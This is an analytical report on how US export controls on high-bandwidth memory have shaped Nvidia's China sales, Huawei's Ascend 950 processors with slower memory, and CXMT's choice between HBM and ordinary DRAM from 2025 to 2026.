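875,000 × 96 GB = 84 million GB of HBM

The licence requirement removed demand for 5.25 million stacks of HBM in two quarters. Huawei, China's leading processor maker, would have needed almost exactly that many for all the Ascend 910Cs it was expected to make in 2025.

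The loss looks much smaller compared with world output. Early in 2025, Micron forecast that worldwide HBM sales would exceed $35 billion that year. The average price per GB is uncertain. Samsung's December 2024 sales to China work out to just under $9 per GB if each stack held 16 GB, and newer types cost more. At $12 per GB, world output would be about 2.9 billion GB, and the memory in the lost H20s would be about 3% of it. If Nvidia had kept losing $8 billion a quarter until the end of the year, the share would have been about 7%. At $15,000 per H20, the two shares fall to about 2% and 6%.

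A loss of a few per cent can still hurt a single supplier, and this one may have contributed to Samsung's poor second quarter of 2025. Any harm to SK hynix was too small to show in its market share that quarter.

### Licences without orders

The US government reversed its position within about three months. Nvidia announced in July 2025 that it was applying to sell the H20 again, after the Trump administration assured it that it would receive the licences, according to The Hill's *Top Republican on House China panel questions reversal of Nvidia chip curbs*. A few Chinese customers received licences, but Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter to the end of July, as Fortune (2025) reported. One remaining obstacle was the US administration's demand for 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, noted in August that the administration had not yet published a regulation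 setting out this requirement.

At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security weaknesses in the H20, and in the following weeks Chinese officials urged companies to avoid it. H20 sales from August to October were about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November earnings call. That would buy about 4,000 processors, compared with roughly 380,000 in the quarter before the licence requirement took full effect. The large orders Nvidia had hoped for never arrived, which the summary attributes to geopolitics and stronger competition within China.

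Some customers had licences and Nvidia had stock, so this looked like a fall in demand, which a ban would have hidden. But the companies were under official pressure, and they may also have been waiting for something better. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese firms showed little interest that year in the RTX 6000D, another processor that Nvidia had cut down to meet US rules, because they hoped for permission to buy more powerful ones. A company that turns down an H20 in the hope of getting an H200 still wants HBM, since the H200 contains almost 50% more of it.

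### The H200 and the chips in Hong Kong

President Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025, and in January 2026 BIS began to review applications case by case. Applicants must certify that the exports will not delay orders from American customers. The H200 has 141 GB of HBM3E with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, the chips pass from TSMC's factories in Taiwan through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff on them before they go to China. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

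In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). That included exports to Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Each company's US licence was thought to allow up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

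In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, put the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, but the Chinese government had not approved imports in volume. On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed processors of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. Kress did not give a reason. The sales were about 2% of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter.

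Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That assumption is weak evidence by itself, because Nvidia made the same one in August and then sold $2.4 billion of them there. Kress's statement that shipments have stopped is better evidence. In early December 2026 the US licensing route is still open, but Nvidia has no current plans to use it.

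The table converts Nvidia's reported sales into amounts of memory, at assumed prices of $12,000 per H20 and $30,000 per H200. It treats all the 2026 sales as H200s.

| Nvidia's quarter | Reported sales | Processors (estimate) | HBM inside (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | $4.6 billion | 383,000 H20s | 37 million GB |
| May–July 2025 | none to China | 0 | 0 |
| August–October 2025 | about $50 million | 4,000 H20s | 0.4 million GB |
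| August–October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 80,000 H200s | 11 million GB |

The estimate of 80,000 H200s fits the reports of about 10,000 each for several companies, but it is hard to reconcile with 600,000 in Hong Kong. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would have cost $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's reported China sales for the quarter. Kessler's testimony also implies that nearly all of them arrived after mid-July. Nvidia may have recorded the sales under customers in other countries, or the chips may still have belonged to Nvidia or a middleman. The 600,000 figure may also be too high, since it comes from two unnamed people.

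Even if the true number is much lower, US licences do not seem to have been the main obstacle by the autumn. Kessler pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Some approvals went through over other agencies' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chinese officials had told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models).

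Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, a seller on the mainland was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per processor, including its share of the rest of the server. The worldwide shortage probably explains some of the increase. But the unofficial price was this high while there was a large stock just across the border in Hong Kong, as one would expect when a government blocks a product that companies want. The United States had stopped the H20 outright for about three months in 2025, but in 2026 the Chinese government did more than the US government to keep HBM out of China.

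### What became of the unsold memory

Memory already mounted in an H20 was hard to reuse, because a stack cannot readily be removed from its package and fitted to a different processor. Nvidia could only sell the whole H20 elsewhere. It sold some outside China in the quarter to July 2025, for what Fortune describes as a $180 million benefit. That is 4% of the $4.5 billion charge, so most of the stranded H20s and their parts were probably still unsold.

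The factories that would have made memory for later H20s could supply other customers. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44.1 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $57.0 billion in the quarter to October, although H20 sales had almost disappeared. VectorShift's summary of the November call lists memory as in short supply. By then, a supplier with spare HBM of a suitable type would have had no trouble selling it.

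Samsung's share of HBM revenue also recovered, rising from 15% in the second quarter of 2025 to 23% in the third. Nvidia was selling hardly any H20s at the time, so the growth must have come mainly from other products. Losing the H20 probably reduced Samsung's sales for some months, but it had no visible lasting effect on how much HBM the industry sold.

### Orders for slower memory

Chinese companies eventually turned to an Nvidia processor with slower memory, though not legacy memory. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia makes the card for professional desktop computers, and US rules allow its sale to China. It has 84 GB of GDDR7, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos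 Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026). GDDR7 is the newest generation of graphics memory.

The controls seem to have caused much of this shift. Stan reports that the companies had lost hope of buying more powerful chips and want the cards mainly for inference. Chinese officials had asked them to use domestic processors for inference, so the orders probably reflect the companies' own preferences more than official policy. Some of the demand might have existed anyway, because a card with a lot of fairly cheap memory is useful for running models even if the buyer can get an H200.

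So far the shift consists only of orders. Nvidia plans to send early samples in December 2026 and to begin commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027. Chinese orders total more than 6 million cards, but Nvidia has indicated that it can make at most 3 million in 2027 for the whole world. It has told partners to expect perhaps 5–10% of what they requested. Buyers who expect such a small share have a reason to order far more than they need, so 6 million is a poor measure of demand.

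The three companies' 3 million cards would contain 252 million GB of GDDR7. If Nvidia delivers 5–10% of them, those cards would contain about 13–25 million GB, still more than the estimated 11 million GB of HBM in the H200s it sold to China from August to October 2026. Those deliveries would be the clearest case so far of controls moving Chinese buyers from HBM to another kind of memory. Nothing in the H20 or H200 episodes points to a similar move towards DDR3, DDR4 or LPDDR4.

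### Memory that American buyers could have used

In a letter on 14 January 2026, Moolenaar raised a different objection to the H200 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The H200 uses HBM3E, as do Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors for American customers. Moolenaar argued that during a shortage, every stack used in a processor for China is unavailable to American buyers. Chinese firms had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, but Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock, so it would need new memory for the rest.

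On those numbers, Nvidia would need to make at least 1.3 million more H200s, containing 183 million GB of HBM3E in total. That is about 6% of the rough estimate of world HBM output in 2025. A B300, one of the leading Blackwell processors, has 288 GB, so the same memory would be enough for about 640,000 of them.

In his letter, Moolenaar welcomed the new rule's requirement that exporters certify there is "sufficient supply" for American customers, but questioned whether Nvidia could meet it. Bloomberg Government's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reported that tight memory supplies were expected to limit the number of licences. Nvidia replied that it could fill every approved H200 order without affecting other customers.

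The passage of the rule that Moolenaar quotes is narrower than the objection. It requires an exporter to certify that its sales will not delay American orders for advanced chips or divert factory capacity for making such chips, but it does not mention memory. A shortage of HBM would therefore count only if it delayed those orders, and that is hard for an outsider to prove when a company plans its production many months ahead. Nvidia could also avoid delaying existing orders by accepting fewer new ones, which would still leave American buyers with fewer chips.

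The shortage does not appear to have held back licences, since officials were speeding up approvals and the Chinese government was restricting imports. Sales also stayed well below the level that worried Moolenaar. The 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong could all have come from the 700,000 that Nvidia was said to have in January, in which case they required no new memory. But American companies could have used those finished processors. If the report is right, about 85 million GB of HBM3E was in storage during a worldwide shortage, and neither American nor Chinese companies could use it.

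### Selling processors to hold back Huawei

According to AI Frontiers, the main strategic argument for the H200 sales is that they take customers away from Huawei. Chinese AI companies prefer Nvidia's processors, which have faster memory and familiar software. If these companies can buy enough Nvidia processors, they order fewer from Huawei, which then has less revenue and fewer developers writing software for its products.

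The argument depends on whether demand or the supply of parts limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei has spare capacity, an H200 can replace an Ascend. If it already sells every processor it can make, the H200 adds to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. Moolenaar took the second view in a December 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He argued that controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM had already kept SMIC and CXMT from making the main parts of AI processors at scale, and cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity.

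The supply estimates for 2026 favour Moolenaar's position, since SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to have far more processor dies than it had memory for, and so no need for more customers. The case for selling H200s would become stronger if Chinese memory production grew until Huawei had to compete for orders, though by then the H200 would be several years old and less competitive.

The strategy also depends on the Chinese government letting the processors in, and so far it has allowed only a small number. Limiting H200s to training while steering inference towards domestic processors protects a large part of Huawei's market, but it also restricts China's supply of AI processors. Various forecasts imply that Chinese HBM production in 2026 will be enough for 250,000 to 600,000 Ascends. Admitting the 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong could therefore roughly double the country's supply of new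 AI processors with HBM, or more than triple it on the lowest forecast.

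## Huawei's Ascend processors and the turn to slower memory

Huawei designs most of the AI processors made in China, and in 2025 it had more processor dies than memory to go with them. It sells its 2026 model, the Ascend 950, in one version with fast memory and another with slower memory that is probably not HBM. Nvidia's Chinese customers turned to slower memory by ordering a graphics card that Nvidia already made, whereas Huawei designed a processor around the memory it could get. Huawei's case is therefore the most direct test of whether a shortage of HBM pushes designers towards substitutes.

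### The Ascend 910C and the two versions of the 950

The Ascend 910C was Huawei's main AI processor in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists it with 128 GB of HBM and a bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s, or 400 GB/s for each of its eight stacks. That is about the speed of the HBM2E that Chinese companies stockpiled before the ban. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, cites a teardown that found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK hynix.

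Huawei announced the Ascend 950 in September 2025. Its rotating chairman, Xu, told customers in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025) that the 950PR was for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training. Both use the same processor die, but Huawei packages each with a different memory of its own design. The prices below are from Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

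| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned or actual launch | 2025 | early 2026 | late 2026 |
| Memory | 128 GB of HBM | 128 GB of "HiBL 1.0" | 144 GB of "HiZQ 2.0" |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Operations per second | 800 trillion (16-bit) | 1,000 trillion (8-bit) | 1,000 trillion (8-bit) |
| Price in September 2026 | over 110,000 yuan | over 80,000 yuan | over 250,000 yuan |

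The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while those in the 910C are about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller to get more working dies from SMIC, which has less experience than TSMC in making large ones. The smaller dies limited the gain in arithmetic power, so the 950PR differs from the 910C mainly in having half the memory bandwidth.

### What slower memory costs in prefill and decode

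The effect of the slower memory depends on the task. Take a model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, a prompt of 4,000 tokens and an answer of 500. In prefill, the processor performs about two operations per weight for each token:

2 × 70 billion × 4,000 = 560 trillion operations

At 1,000 trillion operations a second, either version of the 950 needs at least 0.56 seconds to process the prompt. Reading the 70 GB of weights once takes 0.044 seconds on the 950PR and 0.018 seconds on the 950DT, and the processor can do much of this while it calculates. The 950PR's slower memory therefore adds almost no time. In this simple model, it would matter only for prompts shorter than about 310 tokens.

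In decode, however, the 950PR's bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s limits this model to about 23 tokens a second, so the 500-token answer takes at least 22 seconds. The 950DT's 4 TB/s raises the limit to about 57 tokens a second, and the answer takes at least 9 seconds.

The 950PR's slower memory remains a disadvantage even when the chip serves many users together. Once the weights are loaded, the 950PR has 58 GB left for key-value caches. At the cache size that Patel and Singh calculate for Llama 3 70B, a 4,000-token conversation takes up about 1.3 GB, so the chip can hold caches for about 43 users. Producing one token for each of them requires reading all 128 GB, which takes 80 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 6 milliseconds. The 950DT could read the same data in 32 milliseconds. A model with smaller caches would let the 950PR serve more users at once and make better use of its computing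 capacity.

A data centre can avoid the problem by using 950PRs to process prompts and passing the results to processors with HBM, which generate the answers. The data centre then needs less HBM, but still needs some. The reduction is largest when prompts are long and answers are short.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models that use reinforcement learning and for serving models at scale. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task, so decode makes up much of the work. Their objection is sound for a processor that handles both prompts and decode, but much weaker for one that only reads prompts.

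### Identifying the 950PR's memory

Huawei has not said where or how it makes either kind of memory, so the claim that the 950PR doesn't use HBM is an inference. Epoch AI bases it partly on an image said to show the processor, in which the memory appears too far from the processor dies to be HBM. The timing also fits, since Huawei began making the 950PR early in 2026, when CXMT produced very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR.

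A Reuters report from March supports the inference with accounts from people familiar with the matter. They said that the 950PR used "traditional DDR memory" and that a more expensive version would have HBM, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026).

Some of the specifications also suggest slower memory. TrendForce relays Chinese reports that the Atlas 350, a card built on the 950PR, has 112 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1.4 TB/s. Both figures are exactly seven-eighths of the 950PR's full specification. This would make sense if the memory came in eight equal units and Huawei had disabled one or left it out. Each unit would then hold 16 GB, as much as one of the stockpiled HBM2E stacks, but run at half the speed.

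However, Xu described HiBL 1.0 as a "low-cost HBM". A company can use the term "HBM" loosely for a product it has designed itself, but Xu may have meant it literally. Epoch AI also considers it possible that CXMT made a custom memory for Huawei, somewhere between LPDDR and HBM.

The 950PR therefore probably doesn't use standard HBM, but it is less certain that it uses LPDDR. If Xu's description is literally correct, Huawei has moved to a cheaper kind of HBM, and the 950PR adds to Chinese demand for HBM instead of reducing it.

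### Epoch AI's estimate of production in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It worked out how many processors Huawei could equip from each source of memory available to it. The processor counts in the table are Epoch AI's, and the other columns are calculated from the specifications. An H100-equivalent is the arithmetic performance of one Nvidia H100.

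| Processor and source of memory | Units | Memory (million GB) | H100-equivalents | Total bandwidth (million TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 96 | 380,000 | 1.2 |
| 910C, stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 55 | 350,000 | 1.4 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 23 | 120,000 | 1.0 |
| 950DT, HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 8 | 40,000 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 182 | 890,000 | 3.9 |

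The figure for the 950PR is Huawei's reported shipping target. Epoch AI adopted it after judging that CXMT made enough LPDDR for that many processors. BNN Bloomberg reported that full-scale shipments were expected only in the second half of the year, so a delay of a few months would push many of them into 2027.

Weak demand is unlikely to have held the 950PR back. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips in the spring, and the 950PR's price rose by 20% within weeks, according to The Information. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that 750,000 units would probably not be enough to meet demand. These companies had been reluctant to buy the 910C in large numbers. They preferred the 950PR partly because it worked better with software written for Nvidia's processors, so they may still have cared about memory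 speed.

For the 910C, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile of about 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. It estimates that production in late 2024 and 2025 used 7.6 million of these, including those lost in the one package in five that failed. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 working 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because some of the 2025 processors used smuggled memory instead of the stockpile. The 280,000 figure is sensitive to Huawei's share of the stockpile, and would fall to 150,000 at 70% and rise to 410,000 at 90%.

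The estimate for Chinese HBM depends on how quickly CXMT and a smaller maker, XMC, increase production. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT's HBM capacity grows gradually during the year and that a processor is finished five months after its memory wafer enters the factory. Together these assumptions cut the estimate by three quarters. Epoch AI also assumes that the 950DTs are the 96 GB version, though Huawei lists a 144 GB version too. If each had 144 GB, the same memory would be enough for only 160,000 processors.

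Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggling highly speculative. Epoch took the unusual rise in revenue at two distributors alleged to be involved and divided it by $15 per GB to estimate the amount of memory.

The total of 1.5 million agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expected to ship, which gives some support to the total but not to the breakdown. The first data centre to use 950DTs opened in November and cost 1 billion yuan, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At the September price, that sum would buy at most 4,000 of them. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei began offering Ascend 950 computing to customers abroad on 30 November. The 950DT has therefore arrived roughly on schedule, but neither report shows whether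 Huawei can make 320,000 of them in 2026.

### The comparison with Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI processors in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. It estimates Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share is only 6%.

This measure counts a 950PR the same as a 950DT, so it leaves out the performance lost to the 950PR's slower memory. The 950PR provides about 43% of Huawei's arithmetic power in 2026 but only 31% of its memory bandwidth.

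Huawei is nevertheless slightly closer to Nvidia on bandwidth than on arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that the 950DTs with Chinese HBM have 1.4% of the bandwidth of Nvidia's 2026 output. All 1.5 million Ascends together have about four times as much, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total. In practice Huawei is probably further behind on both measures, because its software is less mature and leaves more of the hardware idle.

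The price comparison has also worsened for Huawei since Epoch AI made it. Epoch AI assumed prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two processors had equal bandwidth per dollar, and the B300 had 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Reuters put the 950DT at more than $37,000, which would give the B300 nearly twice the bandwidth and more than six times the arithmetic per dollar.

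### Why memory may become less of a limit by 2028

Epoch AI also modelled Huawei's output if the company could use only Chinese HBM. It would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's or less until 2028, though the reasons would change. The model divides Nvidia's lead into two factors: how much more usable HBM it has, and how much more arithmetic power it gets from each GB.

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

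The memory gap narrows as Chinese production grows, but improvements in Nvidia's processors widen the gap in arithmetic per GB. Epoch AI concludes that by 2028 the main constraint on Huawei begins to shift from memory supply to processor performance, though its figures for that year show the two factors nearly equal, with memory still slightly larger. If output is measured in bandwidth, memory supply is still much the larger factor in 2028, at 11 compared with 2.9.

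Nvidia's response to the shortage accounts for part of the change. According to early reports, Rubin Ultra, the processor that dominates Epoch AI's 2028 forecast, would have 1 TB of memory. More recent reports suggest that Nvidia is considering much less, and Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. With the same arithmetic units and a quarter of the memory, a processor has four times as much arithmetic per GB. If Rubin Ultra had 1 TB, performance would look like a much smaller part of Huawei's problem, although Nvidia could also make only a smaller number of processors from the same supply of HBM.

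SMIC's manufacturing process limits the performance of Huawei's Ascend processors. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for Rubin. Controls on chipmaking equipment are likely to keep SMIC behind until at least 2030. Huawei therefore plans to put larger dies, or more of them, into each package, and to connect up to 8,192 processors in one system. Connecting many processors can compensate for their individual weakness if the software keeps most communication between nearby processors.

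Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It isn't due in an Ascend chip until 2030, about two years after Epoch AI expects Nvidia to do something similar with a more advanced manufacturing process.

### SemiAnalysis's forecast and the outcome

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 Ascends for that year, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000. They expected the number to fall in 2026 unless smuggling continued, because there would be enough Chinese HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

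Nobody has final figures for 2026 yet. If Epoch AI is roughly right, Huawei's total output nearly doubles instead of falling. The forecast for Chinese HBM seems to have been about right, or even a little high. But the stockpile lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected, and Huawei made large-scale use of the slower memory they had dismissed.

Their forecast looks more accurate if it is applied only to processors with HBM. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei makes 750,000 of these in 2026, slightly fewer than its total for 2025. All the growth in its output comes from the 950PR. The memory ban appears to have stopped the growth of Huawei's HBM-based production, while switching to slower memory let the company keep increasing its output with a more specialised product.

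Switching to slower memory makes up for only part of the HBM shortage. SemiAnalysis expected a lack of Chinese HBM to keep Huawei from making 4.7 million 910Cs in 2026. The 750,000 950PRs are about a sixth of that number, and each has half the bandwidth of a 910C.

### Is this legacy memory?

The planned 950PRs contain a large amount of memory:

750,000 × 128 GB = 96 million GB

If they all had 112 GB, like the Atlas 350, the total would be 84 million GB. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's other 2026 processors have 86 million GB of HBM, which is close to either figure.

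The 1.6 TB/s bandwidth makes it unlikely that the "traditional DDR memory" described by Reuters' sources is an old type such as DDR4. DDR4 usually carries up to 3.2 gigabits per second on each data line, so it would need about 4,000 lines to reach that bandwidth. LPDDR4X, the fastest version of LPDDR4, would need about 3,000. LPDDR5X, at 8.5 gigabits per second, would need about 1,500, which is far more practical for a single processor.

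If the memory is close to LPDDR, as Epoch AI believes, it is almost certainly a current type. CXMT, which supplies phone makers such as Xiaomi, was making LPDDR5X and the newer LPDDR6 in volume by September 2026, according to Huxiu's *长鑫存储宣布第五代DRAM技术平台G5量产，工艺达1c节点级别* (2026). Huawei's decision moves demand from HBM to current conventional DRAM. It could affect legacy memory only indirectly, if CXMT made less DDR4 to supply Huawei.

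The quantity is too small to have much effect on the world market. It equals the memory in 8 million phones with 12 GB each, and phone makers sell more than a billion phones a year. Other AI companies also want LPDDR. Nvidia, which uses it beside the central processors in its servers, was getting only about 60% of what it needed in August 2026, according to Leiphone's *为什么手机内存进入英伟达机柜后，贵过HBM？*. The 950PR's price rose by about a third between the start of the year and September. Higher memory prices may have contributed, but a worldwide shortage would have raised them whatever Huawei did.

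### A stopgap or a lasting change

Huawei's plans suggest that slower memory is mainly a stopgap. Its next processor, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is 2.4 times the bandwidth of the 950DT. The 970, planned for late 2028, is supposed to reach 14.4 TB/s. Epoch AI finds no sign of another processor without HBM in Huawei's published specifications up to 2029, though it notes that a severe shortage could change the plan.

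Huawei does not yet seem to have enough Chinese memory to carry out this plan. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find it themselves. A broker in Shenzhen put the price of one HBM3E stack at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei would have little reason to send customers into that market if it considered slower memory an adequate substitute.

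Buyers also pay about 170,000 yuan ($25,000) more for the 950DT, which has faster memory, than for the 950PR, although the two have the same processor die. At the broker's price, the 950DT's four stacks would cost $16,000, nearly two-thirds of the difference. Huawei may pay less for Chinese stacks, and the cards may differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that customers still want HBM for decode and training.

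Cambricon, another leading Chinese chip designer, has stayed with HBM. Its next processor, the 690, has 196 GB of HBM3, according to a broker's report cited in Guancha's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*.

A cheaper processor for prefill could still outlast the shortage. Epoch AI notes that the 950PR closely resembles Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has the same 4-bit arithmetic speed and bandwidth but uses graphics memory. Nvidia sells this product even though it can buy HBM, so Huawei might have made something like the 950PR without the ban. Xu cited cost as the reason for its choice of memory. The controls probably do more to explain why the 950PR makes up half of Huawei's output than why it exists. Because the two versions share a die, Huawei can probably shift production towards the 950DT when it gets more HBM.

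Chinese companies are also working on new kinds of fast memory. Huawei plans to present an HBM design in February 2027 that has twice as many data connections per unit area as the stacks Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) describes an interface with 4,096 data lines and five layers of silicon bonded directly, copper to copper. It is unclear how close the design is to production. China is well placed to develop this kind of bonding because it already has experience with it in another type of memory and US controls do not cover most of the tools for it.

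Other designers want to place DRAM directly above or below the processor. In a normal package, data enter a die through its edges. If a designer doubles the die's width, its area and potential arithmetic power grow fourfold, but its edges only double in length. Bonding memory across the whole face of the die avoids this mismatch, because the number of connections can grow with the area. Leiphone's *都叫3D芯片，为什么是三门不同的生意？* describes a wave of investment in Chinese start-ups with such designs in 2026, when investors had no settled way to judge them. Heat and manufacturing yield are likely to be the main difficulties. A processor gives off far more heat than the memory dies in an ordinary stack. If the designs succeed, they could permanently lower Chinese demand for standard HBM, though by giving processors faster memory than they have now.

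## CXMT's choice between high-bandwidth memory and ordinary DRAM

Huawei's return to fast memory depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. Since the December 2024 ban, CXMT has had little legal competition in selling HBM stacks to Chinese processor makers. It has still used nearly all of its factories for ordinary DRAM rather than moving a large part of them to HBM. Foreign makers can still sell ordinary DRAM in China, and it became extremely profitable during the AI boom.

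### What CXMT makes

The engineer Zhu Yiming and the city government of Hefei, in eastern China, started CXMT in 2016. Its technology came from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, according to the SemiAnalysis study *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). CXMT licensed many of Qimonda's patents, hired one of its senior engineers, and later recruited people from Korean, Taiwanese and American chip companies. Hefei's investment funds paid for about 80% of the first phase and kept investing through nearly ten years of losses.

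CXMT launched its first chip, an 8-gigabit DDR4, in September 2019, according to its *上市保荐书* (2025), a letter from its sponsoring banks. It has since moved to DDR5 and LPDDR5X. In 2025, LPDDR brought in 66% of its revenue and DDR 32%, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). The audited accounts in CXMT's *审计报告* (2026) show combined sales of 60.2 billion yuan for these two families, its main products, or 97.5% of the total. Wang and colleagues put the combined share at roughly 99%. On any of these figures, HBM brought in very little revenue.

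CXMT's output is also mostly current rather than legacy memory. Its LPDDR5X is as fast as the chips that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron sell for expensive phones, and the company has been moving away from DDR4. Servers, which mostly use DDR5, accounted for 26.5% of its revenue in 2025, up from 8.4% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO* (2026).

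The last two columns of the table are based on Wang and colleagues' estimates of how CXMT divides its factory capacity between HBM and everything else.

| End of year | Total wafer starts per month | For HBM | HBM share | Left for other DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% | 260,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% | 320,000 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% | 365,000 |
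| 2028 (forecast) | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% | 400,000 |

The later forecasts assume that the Chinese government will press CXMT to make more HBM, so they are partly predictions about policy. They also suggest that the controls are likely to reduce the world's supply of conventional DRAM only slightly by shifting CXMT's wafers to HBM. In 2028, even with a fifth of its wafers going to HBM, CXMT would have about 50% more capacity for other DRAM than at the end of 2025. The 30,000 HBM wafers forecast for the end of 2026 equal about 1.5% of the combined capacity of the four largest DRAM makers.

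### The boom in ordinary DRAM

CXMT's revenue was 61.8 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) in 2025, more than two and a half times its 2024 revenue. It took in 50.8 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) in the first three months of 2026, according to Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026). Net profit for that quarter was 33 billion yuan, over four times the profit for all of 2025.

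Very little of the growth came from selling more memory. Compared with the previous quarter, CXMT shipped 11% more bits at an average price about 57% higher:

1.11 × 1.57 ≈ 1.74

Revenue therefore rose by about 74%, but at constant prices it would have risen by only 11%. Prices had risen by 63% and 68% in the previous two quarters. Over the three quarters, CXMT's average price rose to 4.3 times its starting level.

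CXMT's listing announcement, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), attributes the shortage behind these prices mainly to AI demand and the large manufacturers' reallocation of capacity. It also says that CXMT earned a fairly small share of its revenue from AI. CXMT therefore benefited from the boom mainly because the large manufacturers moved capacity away from ordinary DRAM, which they would have done without export controls.

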